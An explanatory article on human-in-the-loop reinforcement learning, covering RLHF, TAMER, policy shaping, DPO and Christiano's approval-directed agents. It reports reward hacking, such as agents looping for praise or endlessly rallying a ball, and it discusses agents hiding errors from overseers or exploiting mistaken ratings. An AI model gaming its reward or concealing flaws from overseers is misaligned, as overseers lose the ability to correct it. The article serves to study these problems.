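# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: how far people can direct AI agents through their choices

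## Reinforcement learning and the places where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. An agent here means any AI system that takes a sequence of actions, such as a robot arm moving crates or a language model running commands on a computer. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning adds an overseer, a person whose judgement should direct the agent. The overseer trains or steers the agent while it works by approving or correcting its actions, taking over, or choosing among options.

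The field grew out of the need to put an agent's goal into numbers, which for many jobs nobody knows how to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) gives two examples, a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. People who could not put either goal into numbers can often still tell good behaviour from bad when they see it.

### The vocabulary, with a mailbox as the example

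An agent that tidies a mailbox can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Its state is its situation at a given moment, such as the messages in the inbox, the folders and the message now open. Its actions are what it can do in that state, such as deleting the message, filing it or drafting a reply. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action. For example, the designer might give 1 point for every message that leaves the inbox and subtract 10 whenever the owner needs a message that no longer exists.

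Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return, the sum of all rewards over the run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the last message in the inbox is an invoice. Deleting it earns 1 point immediately, but three steps later the owner looks for it and the agent loses 10. With γ at 0.9, the return from deleting is 1 − 0.9³ × 10, or −6.29. Filing it also earns 1 point, but the agent has to pick a folder first, so the point arrives one step later and counts as 0.9. These two returns are action values, which are the expected returns from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. The value of the state is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the current policy files invoices 80 percent of the time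 and deletes them 20 percent, the state is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−6.29), or about −0.54.

The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Filing has an advantage of about 1.44 here, and deleting has an advantage of about −5.75. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains advantage as the gain from taking an action once and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. Advantage therefore depends on the agent's current policy. Once the agent files every invoice, filing has an advantage of zero, even though it is as good a choice as before. This matters for human feedback because some methods treat a person's praise or blame as an estimate of advantage.

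The agent's choice in this example depends on the designer's settings. If γ is 0.3 instead of 0.9, deleting the invoice is worth 0.73 and filing it 0.3, so an agent that maximises return will delete it. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues from facts like this that the usual picture of an agent learning by itself is misleading. People choose the problem, define the states, actions and reward, set up the learning, decide whether to deploy the result, and maintain it afterwards.

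### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to involve people is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which replaces the hand-written reward with a model of people's preferences. The system produces two outputs for the same task, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, engineers fit a reward model, usually another neural network, that gives any output a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the common fitting rule, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), where R is the score. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Engineers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the reward model's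 scores, which stand in for the person's own judgment. This training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes an early version, built with OpenAI for Atari games and simulated robots. A person saw pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the one that showed more progress towards the goal. The person had to review only about 0.1 percent of the agent's behaviour, which amounted to several hundred or several thousand pairs. In some cases, half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough. The simulated robot learned to do backflips, a goal that nobody had written into its environment. But when feedback stopped early in training, the reward model could overestimate the reward in situations that no person had judged. In one game, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely without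 winning or losing the point. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want.

The procedure is simpler for language models than the mailbox example suggests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a whole response usually counts as one action, the episode ends there, and developers usually leave out discounting. The policy also starts as a capable pretrained language model, whereas a classical agent starts by acting at random. To train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

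RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model when a program can confirm its result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, so people don't need to compare outputs. Lambert associates the preference stage mostly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and reports that reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models. Much of a coding agent's behaviour may therefore come from rewards that didn't depend on people's comparisons.

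### Where a person can enter

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a person between the agent and its environment, where they can alter the states the agent observes, the actions it sends out, and the rewards it gets back. This scheme covers the time when the agent is running and learning. Including what people do before and after that brings the number of entry points to seven.

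- A designer writes the reward, like the 1 and the −10 above. Whatever the designer forgets is missing from the goal. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, cite an agent in a boat race that earned the most reward by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.
- A person compares finished outputs, for instance two tidied versions of the same mailbox. This is by far the most common form in current RLHF. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, who surveyed 141 papers, nevertheless consider it "just a very limited way to provide feedback".
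- A person rates single actions, with a thumbs-up for filing the invoice. Kaufmann and colleagues explain why people seldom stand in for the whole reward function in this way: it takes constant effort, learning has to wait for each rating, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. There is also a delay. By the time the rating arrives the agent has moved on, and as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note, the rating might refer to one state or to a whole stretch of behaviour.
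- A person corrects the agent or takes over from it, by moving the invoice out of the bin or by doing the filing personally. If the correction comes after the agent has finished, a record exists of what it did wrong. If the person steps in halfway, one can only estimate what the agent would have gone on to do.
- The owner approves a plan. Before touching anything, the agent lists the folders it will create and the senders whose mail it will delete, and the owner agrees, refuses or strikes out a line.
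- The owner sets standing rules, which are permission decisions made in advance for whole classes of action: filing is fine, sending needs a question first, deleting never happens. Everyday English would call such a rule a policy, but it belongs to the owner, and the agent's policy is something else.
- Somebody stops the agent. An emergency stop prevents harm without suggesting a better action, and Kaufmann and colleagues regard it as too sparse a signal to learn a reward from without other feedback.

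### Training signals and runtime decisions

These inputs differ in what they change. Some, called training signals, alter the policy's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine how the agent behaves. The agent acts differently in similar situations from then on, including when nobody is watching and when it works for someone else. A runtime decision changes only what happens now, so the invoice stays where it is but the weights don't change.

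A person's input was a training signal if it still affects what the agent does after the session is closed, every saved setting is wiped, and the agent is put back in the same state. Comparisons collected for RLHF meet this test, and so does a designer's reward once the agent has trained on it. Approving a plan or pressing stop normally doesn't. Ratings and corrections meet it only if a developer collects them and trains on them.

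Arzate Cruz and Igarashi distinguish four places where training signals can enter the learning algorithm. The algorithm can add the person's feedback to the reward, or use it to adjust the policy directly, which is called policy shaping. It can also let the person guide exploration, so that the agent spends its trials on actions worth trying, or combine the person's estimate of how well a state will turn out with the agent's own. An owner's instruction to "file invoices" could be used in any of these four ways, and the resulting agents could differ.

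People direct most of today's office and coding agents through decisions made at runtime. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is typical in letting users set rules that allow a tool, forbid it, or require the agent to ask before each use. According to the documentation, the program around the model enforces these rules, not the model itself. A user's written instructions influence what the model attempts but not what the program allows. In manual mode, the user reviews every action, and a deletion the user refuses does not happen. The model can read the refusal, which may affect the rest of the session, but its weights do not change, so it may propose the same deletion in a new session.

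A lasting effect is therefore poor evidence that an intervention trained the model. A rule in a settings file can block every deletion for a year without making the model any less likely to attempt one, and the protection ends when the file is removed.

Some products use one input for both purposes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model in the coding tool Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion, which settles that edit. Cursor also used the record of accepted and rejected suggestions for reinforcement learning and released new versions of the model several times a day. Jackson et al. call this approach unusual and say that most other providers train on static datasets. Cursor extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer, training it on real users' sessions and producing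 a new version every five hours.

People can also use a block to teach the agent. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid with lava pits, each of which carries a reward of −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer stops the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a penalty at least as large as the one for falling in. The block prevents the accident at runtime, and the penalty serves as a training signal that makes another attempt less likely. Nothing the agent receives shows that a person was involved, because the grid itself could produce the same penalty and unchanged position.

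### The case for directing agents through their choices

Reward hacking is possible because the agent maximises a number that is only a proxy for what people want. One response is choice-level feedback, in which people indicate which action, plan or option the agent should take in a given situation, and their answers are not turned into a reward for it to maximise. The argument that choice-level feedback keeps people in charge has four premises.

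1. Feedback on choices shapes behaviour as intended. For a training signal, this means that the policy comes to make the choices the overseer favoured, and makes them for new messages as well as old ones. For a runtime decision, it means that a yes or a no has the effect the overseer expected.
2. The interface puts the important choices before the person. The owner of the mailbox gets to decide about the invoice, and not only about the name of the folder.
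3. The person judges them well. A good overseer lets few harmful actions through and also blocks few useful ones, so judgement quality has to count both kinds of error.
4. One person can make enough such judgements. The number of decisions a person can make in an hour has to match the number that the agent's work requires.

Conclusion: people keep directing the agent.

The argument needs all four premises to hold at once. An owner with excellent judgement and plenty of time still loses the invoice if the agent asks about folders but deletes files without asking. Premises 3 and 4 also depend on the same limited attention, since an owner who has to rule on 300 actions in a morning has less time for each than one who rules on three. The word "keep" makes the conclusion a claim about the future, so the premises must remain true as agents take on longer tasks and their users grow used to them.

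## Judging a choice versus setting a reward

The first premise of the case for directing agents through their choices is that feedback on choices shapes behaviour as intended. Whether it does depends on how the learning algorithm uses a person's "good" or "bad". If a person says "good" when an agent files an invoice, the algorithm can treat this as feedback on the choice, meaning that the agent should file that invoice, or as a reward, a number that the agent adds to all the other rewards it expects.

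A person who presses a thumbs-up button may be judging the agent's choice or setting a reward, and the press alone doesn't show which. The algorithm's designer decides, usually in advance, which of the two the algorithm will treat it as.

### The praise loop

Suppose a robot stands three steps from a door, and reaching the door ends the run. Its owner says "good" at every step towards the door, which counts as +1, and says nothing when the robot steps back, which counts as 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the door earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. A robot that maximises reward therefore never reaches the door. It can earn even more, 5.74, by first taking two steps towards the door and then stepping back and forth just short of it.

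| Discount factor | Walk to the door | Take two steps, then go back and forth | What a reward maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.67 | finishes |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 2.37 | loops |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.74 | loops |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 50.75 | loops |

The switch comes at a discount factor γ of about 0.618. An agent one step from the door earns 1 by finishing. If it steps back, returns and then finishes, it earns γ + γ², which is more than 1 when γ is above that threshold.

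A robot that treats the same praise as labels for its actions learns that "forward" is right on each of the three squares, so it walks through the door. Repeated praise makes it more confident in those choices but isn't a reward it can accumulate.

The owner could also repair the reward by subtracting 1 point for every step back. Going back and forth from the last square is then worth about −0.53, which is less than finishing is worth. But the owner has to make sure that no route back to an earlier square gives a net gain in reward, which is a strange requirement for someone who only wanted to tell the agent that a choice was good.

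### What people mean by praise and blame

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used loops of this kind to find out which reading people have in mind. They had people teach a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left and should follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house, staying off the four garden tiles. A teacher who comments on actions will praise steps towards the house, scold steps onto garden tiles, and praise the dog for leaving the garden. The dog can then walk up the path, cut down through the garden and return to the start, receiving four praises and two scoldings on every lap.

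In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Of these, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop that would bring a dog a net gain, by their own account of what dogs like. The lap through the garden earned +1.20 on average. These teachers thought dogs take the future into account: 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The type of reward made little difference. Among 80 further people, loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 who used shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of the 40 who used only words.

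Judging isolated moves might hide that good teachers withdraw praise as the pupil improves. Ho and colleagues therefore programmed a dog to get better over several days whatever its teacher did, and then sent it round the loop. After two faultless days, the dog still earned an average of +0.67 per lap. After seven, it earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, although people were still praising each correct step. The evidence against interpreting feedback as reward is therefore weaker for long training than for short.

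In the third experiment, real learning algorithms controlled the cartoon character. In each of three versions, 180 people trained one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four algorithms maximised reward, and two inferred from the feedback which behaviour the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but teachers had more success in getting the inferring algorithms to enter the house. People did not reduce their praise when a reward maximiser exploited it. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival and punished straying trained all the reward maximisers, but people didn't teach that way. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task less well.

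The participants were paid online workers teaching cartoon dogs and children on nine tiles, so the numbers will not carry over to an office agent. The mechanism might carry over, because it needs only ordinary praise and a competent optimiser. There is also some evidence about how people receive feedback. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one.

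One result fits neither reading. In the first experiment, 15 people roughly followed the pattern of praising correct actions and punishing wrong ones, but another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house. They seem to have been judging the tile rather than the move. An algorithm that treated their praise as a label on the action would count those steps away from the house as correct.

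### Learning from praise without adding it up

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method that treats a person's feedback as a label on the agent's choice. The agent acts, and a person presses a key for good or bad. A model learns to predict that signal from the situation and the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It never sums predictions over future steps, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before pressing the key.

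This turns the problem into supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The program must still work out which action each label belongs to. In one task the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond, so the program spread each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. When the trainer pressed nothing, the program left the model unchanged, since the trainer might have stopped watching. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game.

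The loop problem is directly connected to how far ahead the agent looks. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier systems had all discounted human reward more steeply than is usual, and that no one had remarked on it. They suspected this was because people are generous with reward. In data from two earlier TAMER tasks, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total, including several whose Tetris agents could barely clear a line.

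To test the effect, they modelled the feedback of 19 trainers on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and had an agent maximise the reward each model predicted at different discount factors. The agent performed as badly as possible with all 19 models at a discount factor of 1, and with 18 of them at 0.99. The agents collected more predicted human reward as they got worse at the task.

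Those trainers had originally taught an agent with a discount factor of zero, so their habits might have suited that setting. In a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent in a maze with the discount factor set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the factor rose. The difference was highly significant between 0 and 1, but not between 0 and 0.7. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback added up to a positive total around at least one loop in the maze.

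Both experiments used tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, where looping does the most harm. Knox and Stone do not claim that zero is the ideal setting in all cases. But in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, they found that people's positive bias can also cause problems in tasks that continue indefinitely, when the agent updates its estimates mainly for states near its current one.

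### Policy shaping

TAMER still predicts a quantity of praise. Griffith and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is correct, and allow for the person being mistaken. Let C be the chance that a label is right, and D the number of good labels minus the number of bad ones for an action in a given state. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand and the labels are independent, each good label multiplies the odds that it is right by C/(1 − C), and each bad label divides them by the same amount. The probability that the action is right is then

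C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8 and D = 2 this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With no labels, or equal numbers of each kind, it is 0.5.

The agent also has its own probability of choosing each action, learned from experience. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) describes how policy shaping multiplies this by the probability, based on human feedback, that the action is right, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that from experience alone the mailbox agent would delete an invoice with probability 0.7 and file it with probability 0.3. The owner has twice called filing right and has never commented on deleting, so deleting has a 0.5 probability of being right. Filing scores 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 and deleting 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the agent files 45 percent of the time. More praise for filing can raise that only to 46 percent, because its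 probability of being right is already close to 1. Two "wrong" labels for deleting would raise it to 87 percent. With this method, the owner has to object to the bad option as well as praise the good one.

The result also depends on setting C correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) reports that a wrong value severely damaged performance in simulations of a small version of Pac-Man. If C is set to 80 percent for a trainer who is right only 20 percent of the time, two "good" labels lead the program to assign 94 percent confidence to an action that has a 6 percent chance of being right. When C is set correctly, a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, and a trainer who is right half the time provides no useful information.

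Two surveys classify the method differently. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says it treats feedback as direct labels on the policy, while *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists it under feedback as reward. The formula supports the first description because no term in it adds up future labels.

### Praise as a comparison

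"Good" can also mean "better than what you usually do". COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, interprets feedback this way. Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback as sampling the action's value under the best policy in TAMER, and its advantage over the agent's current policy in COACH. After each piece of feedback, COACH makes the action more likely if the signal was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the signal's size. It leaves the policy unchanged when the person gives no feedback.

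These readings of feedback lead to different results when an agent performs badly but is improving. Suppose an agent that used to delete invoices now files one in the wrong folder, and its relieved owner says "good". Policy shaping treats the praise as evidence that the folder was correct. COACH only makes the action somewhat more likely, and its model of feedback predicts that the owner will criticize the same action once the agent usually finds the correct folder.

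If feedback measures advantage, as COACH assumes, praise should also fade, because a correct action has no advantage for an agent that always takes it. In the dog experiments, praise for correct steps fell day by day, but after seven days without a mistake it still averaged about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, rather than the predicted zero. People therefore appear to use feedback both to judge choices and to set rewards.

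A related problem affects the comparisons between clips of behaviour that RLHF learns from. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead respond to regret, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best the agent could have done from where it started.

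Suppose each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal. In clip A, the agent starts ten steps away and takes two steps towards the goal. In clip B, it starts four steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Clip A has no regret, because the agent did as well as it could. Clip B has a regret of 4, because the agent has spent two steps and is now two steps further from the goal. If regret replaces summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the formula predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer A. Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted real people's preferences better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned with it led to behaviour people liked more.

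If people's preferences express regret, a system that assumes they express summed reward will learn a "reward model" that actually approximates each action's advantage relative to the best available one. That advantage already accounts for future consequences, so adding it up over future steps counts them twice. It is safer to choose the highest-scoring action at each step, as TAMER does.

### Two hard cases

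Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. That makes it look like pure choice-level feedback, but the derivation starts from a reward. RLHF maximises a reward R minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy. The policy that does this best has a known form:

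π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the reference policy, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting formula for people's choices contains only the policy and the reference, and DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For example, if training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the formula with β = 1 gives an 80 percent chance that a person prefers the first.

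Any policy that DPO produces is therefore also optimal for some reward, so the lack of a separate reward model doesn't distinguish judging a choice from setting a reward. One practical difference is that in RLHF the reward model scores new responses generated by the policy, so training can push the policy towards responses that no person has judged and that the reward model scores too highly. DPO trains on the recorded pairs and doesn't need to score new responses, though its policy must still answer new prompts.

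DPO also shows that the distinction between judging a choice and setting a reward can disappear. When a whole response counts as one action and the episode ends there, there is no later praise to collect. Ho and colleagues note that the two readings make identical predictions when there is only a single choice. The difference returns when a language model works as an agent and takes many actions in a row.

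The other hard case is more general, because any approval can be written as a reward with a discount factor of zero. The agent receives the approval score as its reward and maximises only the next one. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point, since its two models diverge only if the learner gives enough weight to future feedback. So no purely mathematical test can show that a number is an approval and not a reward.

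Some labels are even safe to add up. If the owner gives 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, the highest possible total is 0, and the robot by the door earns it only by walking straight through. Exact regret, with its sign reversed, has the same property. But a learned model can easily lose it. If the model scores each forward step at 0.1 instead of 0, and each step back at 0, the robot can again raise its total by looping back and forth.

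The two remaining differences are the horizon over which the agent maximises the signal and whether the person was judging an action, with its likely consequences in mind, or a result. Problems arise when the horizon doesn't suit the kind of judgement. In the praise loop, the person judges actions but the agent maximises over a long horizon. The opposite mismatch also fails. An owner who says "good" only when the robot reaches the door is judging a result, and a robot with a discount factor of zero learns only the last of the three steps. With a factor of 0.9, the same praise makes the first step worth 0.81 and the loop worth nothing, so the robot goes to the door.

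With a short horizon, the person has to do the long-term thinking instead of the agent. If the owner doesn't foresee a consequence of deleting an invoice, the signal won't reflect it. The same limit applies to approval-directed agents and to MONA, a training method that combines short-horizon learning with an overseer's foresight.

### What a reward can do that a label cannot

That limit is the best argument for learning a reward. Knox and Stone found the short horizon safer, but they also explain its drawback. A reward summed over the whole task can express the goal itself, for instance 0 for reaching the door and −1 for every other step. An agent with that reward can find a route its trainer did not know. If someone blocks the usual route, it can look for another because the goal has not changed, whereas an agent that has learned "forward is right on this square" walks into the obstacle.

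The gap was large in Tetris. In Knox and Stone's comparison, TAMER cleared 66 lines per game by the third game, more than any other method at that stage. But a program that searched for policies by their game score learned almost nothing in its first 500 games, then cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better.

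Generalisation is a less clear-cut advantage of setting a reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the basic form of policy shaping, which collects labels separately for every pair of state and action, so a label on one invoice does not help with the next. TAMER does generalise to new states, because its model predicts praise from features that the states share. A reward, however, lets an agent learn from experience that nobody has labelled, because a reward model can score unlimited episodes, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. They add that engineers can test the model separately before any agent trains on it.

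The simulated backflip from the early work by OpenAI and DeepMind shows the benefit, since people could recognise a good flip without knowing which joint movements would produce one. People have to judge results in such tasks, and a long horizon suits this. However, the agent is again maximising a proxy, which allows reward hacking.

### Edits and corrections of language models

People constantly give writing and coding assistants another kind of feedback by editing their output. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit can be treated as a label, a preference or a cost. Suppose the mailbox agent drafts a reply and the owner rewrites its first sentence. The developer can use the edited reply as a label and train the model to produce it. The developer can also record that the owner prefers the edited reply to the draft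 and train on that preference with DPO. Or the developer can count the owner's changes and train the model to keep that number low, which treats the edit as a cost, or a reward with its sign reversed.

Under the label reading, if the owner fixed only the worst sentence, the model learns to copy the flaws the owner left in. The preference reading requires only that the edited version be better than the original, even if it still has flaws. The cost reading requires a model that predicts edits accurately, including for replies unlike any in the data. It also has a loophole that resembles the praise loop. An owner who sends a draft without reading it makes no edits, so the draft gets the same zero cost as a perfect one.

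Misra and colleagues prove that the best method depends on the user, the data and the model, so they train several versions and let an algorithm choose among them according to how much users edit each one's output. In tests on two writing tasks, this combination beat the methods that relied on one reading, though the users were simulated.

Turning a correction into a score can also lose what the person contributed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in 2,000 model responses and asked other models to improve them, with or without simulated user feedback. A large model fixed 95.6 percent with feedback and 86.3 percent without, while a small one fixed 77.9 percent with feedback and 42.7 percent without. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70 to 89 percent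 and the small model's from 26 to 53 percent.

The researchers then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, and had a strong language model judge which version was better. For the large model's revisions of real conversations, the judge chose the corrected version only 34 percent of the time. The figures for real conversations are shaky because human checkers agreed poorly with the automatic test of whether a problem was solved. With planted errors, where agreement was good, the judge still chose the corrected version in only 54.6 percent of such cases for the large model. A developer who used a judge like this to supply the reward would often train the model away from what the user had asked for.

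Corrections also leave open how widely they apply. Choice-level feedback concerns an action in one situation, and the person rarely says which other situations it covers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is fair for this user, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone else's recipes. According to their automatic filter, only 47.9 percent of the feedback in real conversations should apply to all users who ask the same question.

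Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, build this distinction into training. Their system splits a user's message into parts and checks each one against the original request. If every valid answer must satisfy a part, such as the correction of a factual error, the system changes the model's default behaviour. If a part asks for one of several valid kinds of answer, such as a kitchen analogy, the system trains a second component to learn when that kind of refinement is appropriate. It doesn't train on unrelated requests or ambiguous remarks. The language model itself sorts the parts, so a misjudged remark about one recipe can still change the default for all recipes.

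## Acting on an overseer's approval rather than on results

An agent that maximises only its next score needs someone else to think ahead. Paul Christiano, who later worked on the early RLHF system that learned from pairs of clips, proposed leaving this to the overseer. *Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Approval here means the overseer's judgement of an action before knowing its results.

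The overseer rarely rates anything because the agent predicts the ratings, so one person can oversee many agents at once. TAMER predicts a quick key press, whereas Christiano's agent predicts what the overseer would answer after a few hours' thought. For example, a mailbox owner who glances at an old invoice might say "delete", but might say "keep" after reading the tax rules. Christiano's agent should act on the second answer.

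Christiano contrasts approval-directed behaviour with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent picks whatever action best achieves some outcome. A goal-directed chess program makes moves that win, while an approval-directed one makes moves that its overseer thinks are good. The approval-directed program can choose moves no better than the weaker player of the two, itself or its overseer, would, because a move has to look good to both.

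### Christiano's argument

The proposal assumes that the agent can predict how the overseer would rate an action after careful thought. Christiano thinks this is an ordinary prediction problem that a capable AI should be good at. Even a fairly weak system could learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them. An unsure agent can also ask, as long as the overseer approves of asking.

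The overseer's ratings must also reflect consequences, with one action rated above another if it seems likely to turn out better. It is harder to decide how far apart the ratings should be. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives waiting 0.995 whatever the state of the bridge, because needless caution does little harm, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent waits.

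Christiano also expects mistakes to do limited damage. If a bored overseer rates actions superficially, the agent works carelessly, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is worse, because it has a reason to hide the error from people who might correct it.

The last step in the argument is that the overseer can improve along with the agent. An overseer who sets a goal for a very powerful agent must be able to judge every outcome it might bring about, while one who rates actions only has to judge the next action and can correct the agent when it goes wrong. On this view, the overseer may need to be only slightly more capable than the agent. A person can start with a weak agent, use its help to judge a stronger one, and so on.

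This argument requires that the agent hide no important information from the overseer, but it allows the overseer to be slower than the agent. Christiano thinks it would be fine for a person to need days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. But if the agent makes thousands of such decisions a day, the overseer can examine only a few, and predictions have to replace evaluation for the rest.

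### Approval of the agent's own reasoning

An approval-directed agent also has to decide how to think. If it runs a calculation because the result will help it predict the overseer's rating, then it has a goal after all, which is to predict accurately. Christiano answers that internal decisions can be approval-directed too. The agent would run the calculation because the overseer would approve of running it.

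He gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, and the rule worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The program would then have made this internal decision by predicting his approval, and could have requested more labels when the prediction was uncertain.

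An agent cannot choose every step of its computation by predicting the overseer's approval, because the prediction itself takes computation. Some steps, such as copying a number from one place to another, happen only because they are the program's next instruction. Christiano points out that goal-directed programs also rely on basic instructions that run without reference to a goal.

Having the overseer approve an agent's internal steps has two possible benefits. First, the agent could outperform its overseer. A chess program, for example, might play better than the person overseeing it if it made billions of choices about which lines to explore, each with that person's approval. Second, the agent could be kept from exploiting errors in the ratings. An agent that maximises approval has a reason to look for bad actions that the overseer would mistakenly rate highly. If the overseer must also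 approve the search for such actions, the agent would have no approved reason to begin it. This defence works only if the agent's predictions about its internal steps are more reliable than the ratings it might exploit.

### Objections

IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects two kinds of objection. The first is that an approval-directed agent still maximises a score, so it might just be an ordinary goal-directed agent. The second is that predicting a person may require machinery that itself pursues goals. People plan, so a good model of a person has to model planning, and a planner inside the agent could eventually take over its behaviour.

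Christiano answered the second objection by proposing approval of internal steps, but he did not consider the matter settled. He called it probably the most important follow-up question and expected the answer to depend on how AI developed. In 2014 he doubted that developers could produce approval-directed agents by searching through opaque programs and keeping those that behaved well. He later withdrew that conclusion, which matters because training today's neural networks resembles such a search.

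Another objection is that the agent may know something the overseer doesn't. Suppose the mailbox agent has read a message in another thread that makes an apparently useless invoice important. Christiano's wording covers this case, because the agent has to predict how the owner would rate the deletion if the owner understood the situation. But real ratings come from owners who haven't read the other message, so a predictor trained on them may learn how owners rate deletions when they are uninformed. Christiano suggests giving overseers the time and tools to understand what the agent is thinking, which is itself a substantial research problem.

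Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a predictor of approval might generalise badly. He was responding to the claim that a system using predicted answers in place of a person's would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if the system would also have failed with a real person. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this only "so long as nothing goes wrong". A simulated person answering the hundredth question may not remember the previous 99, as a real person would, and so could answer differently.

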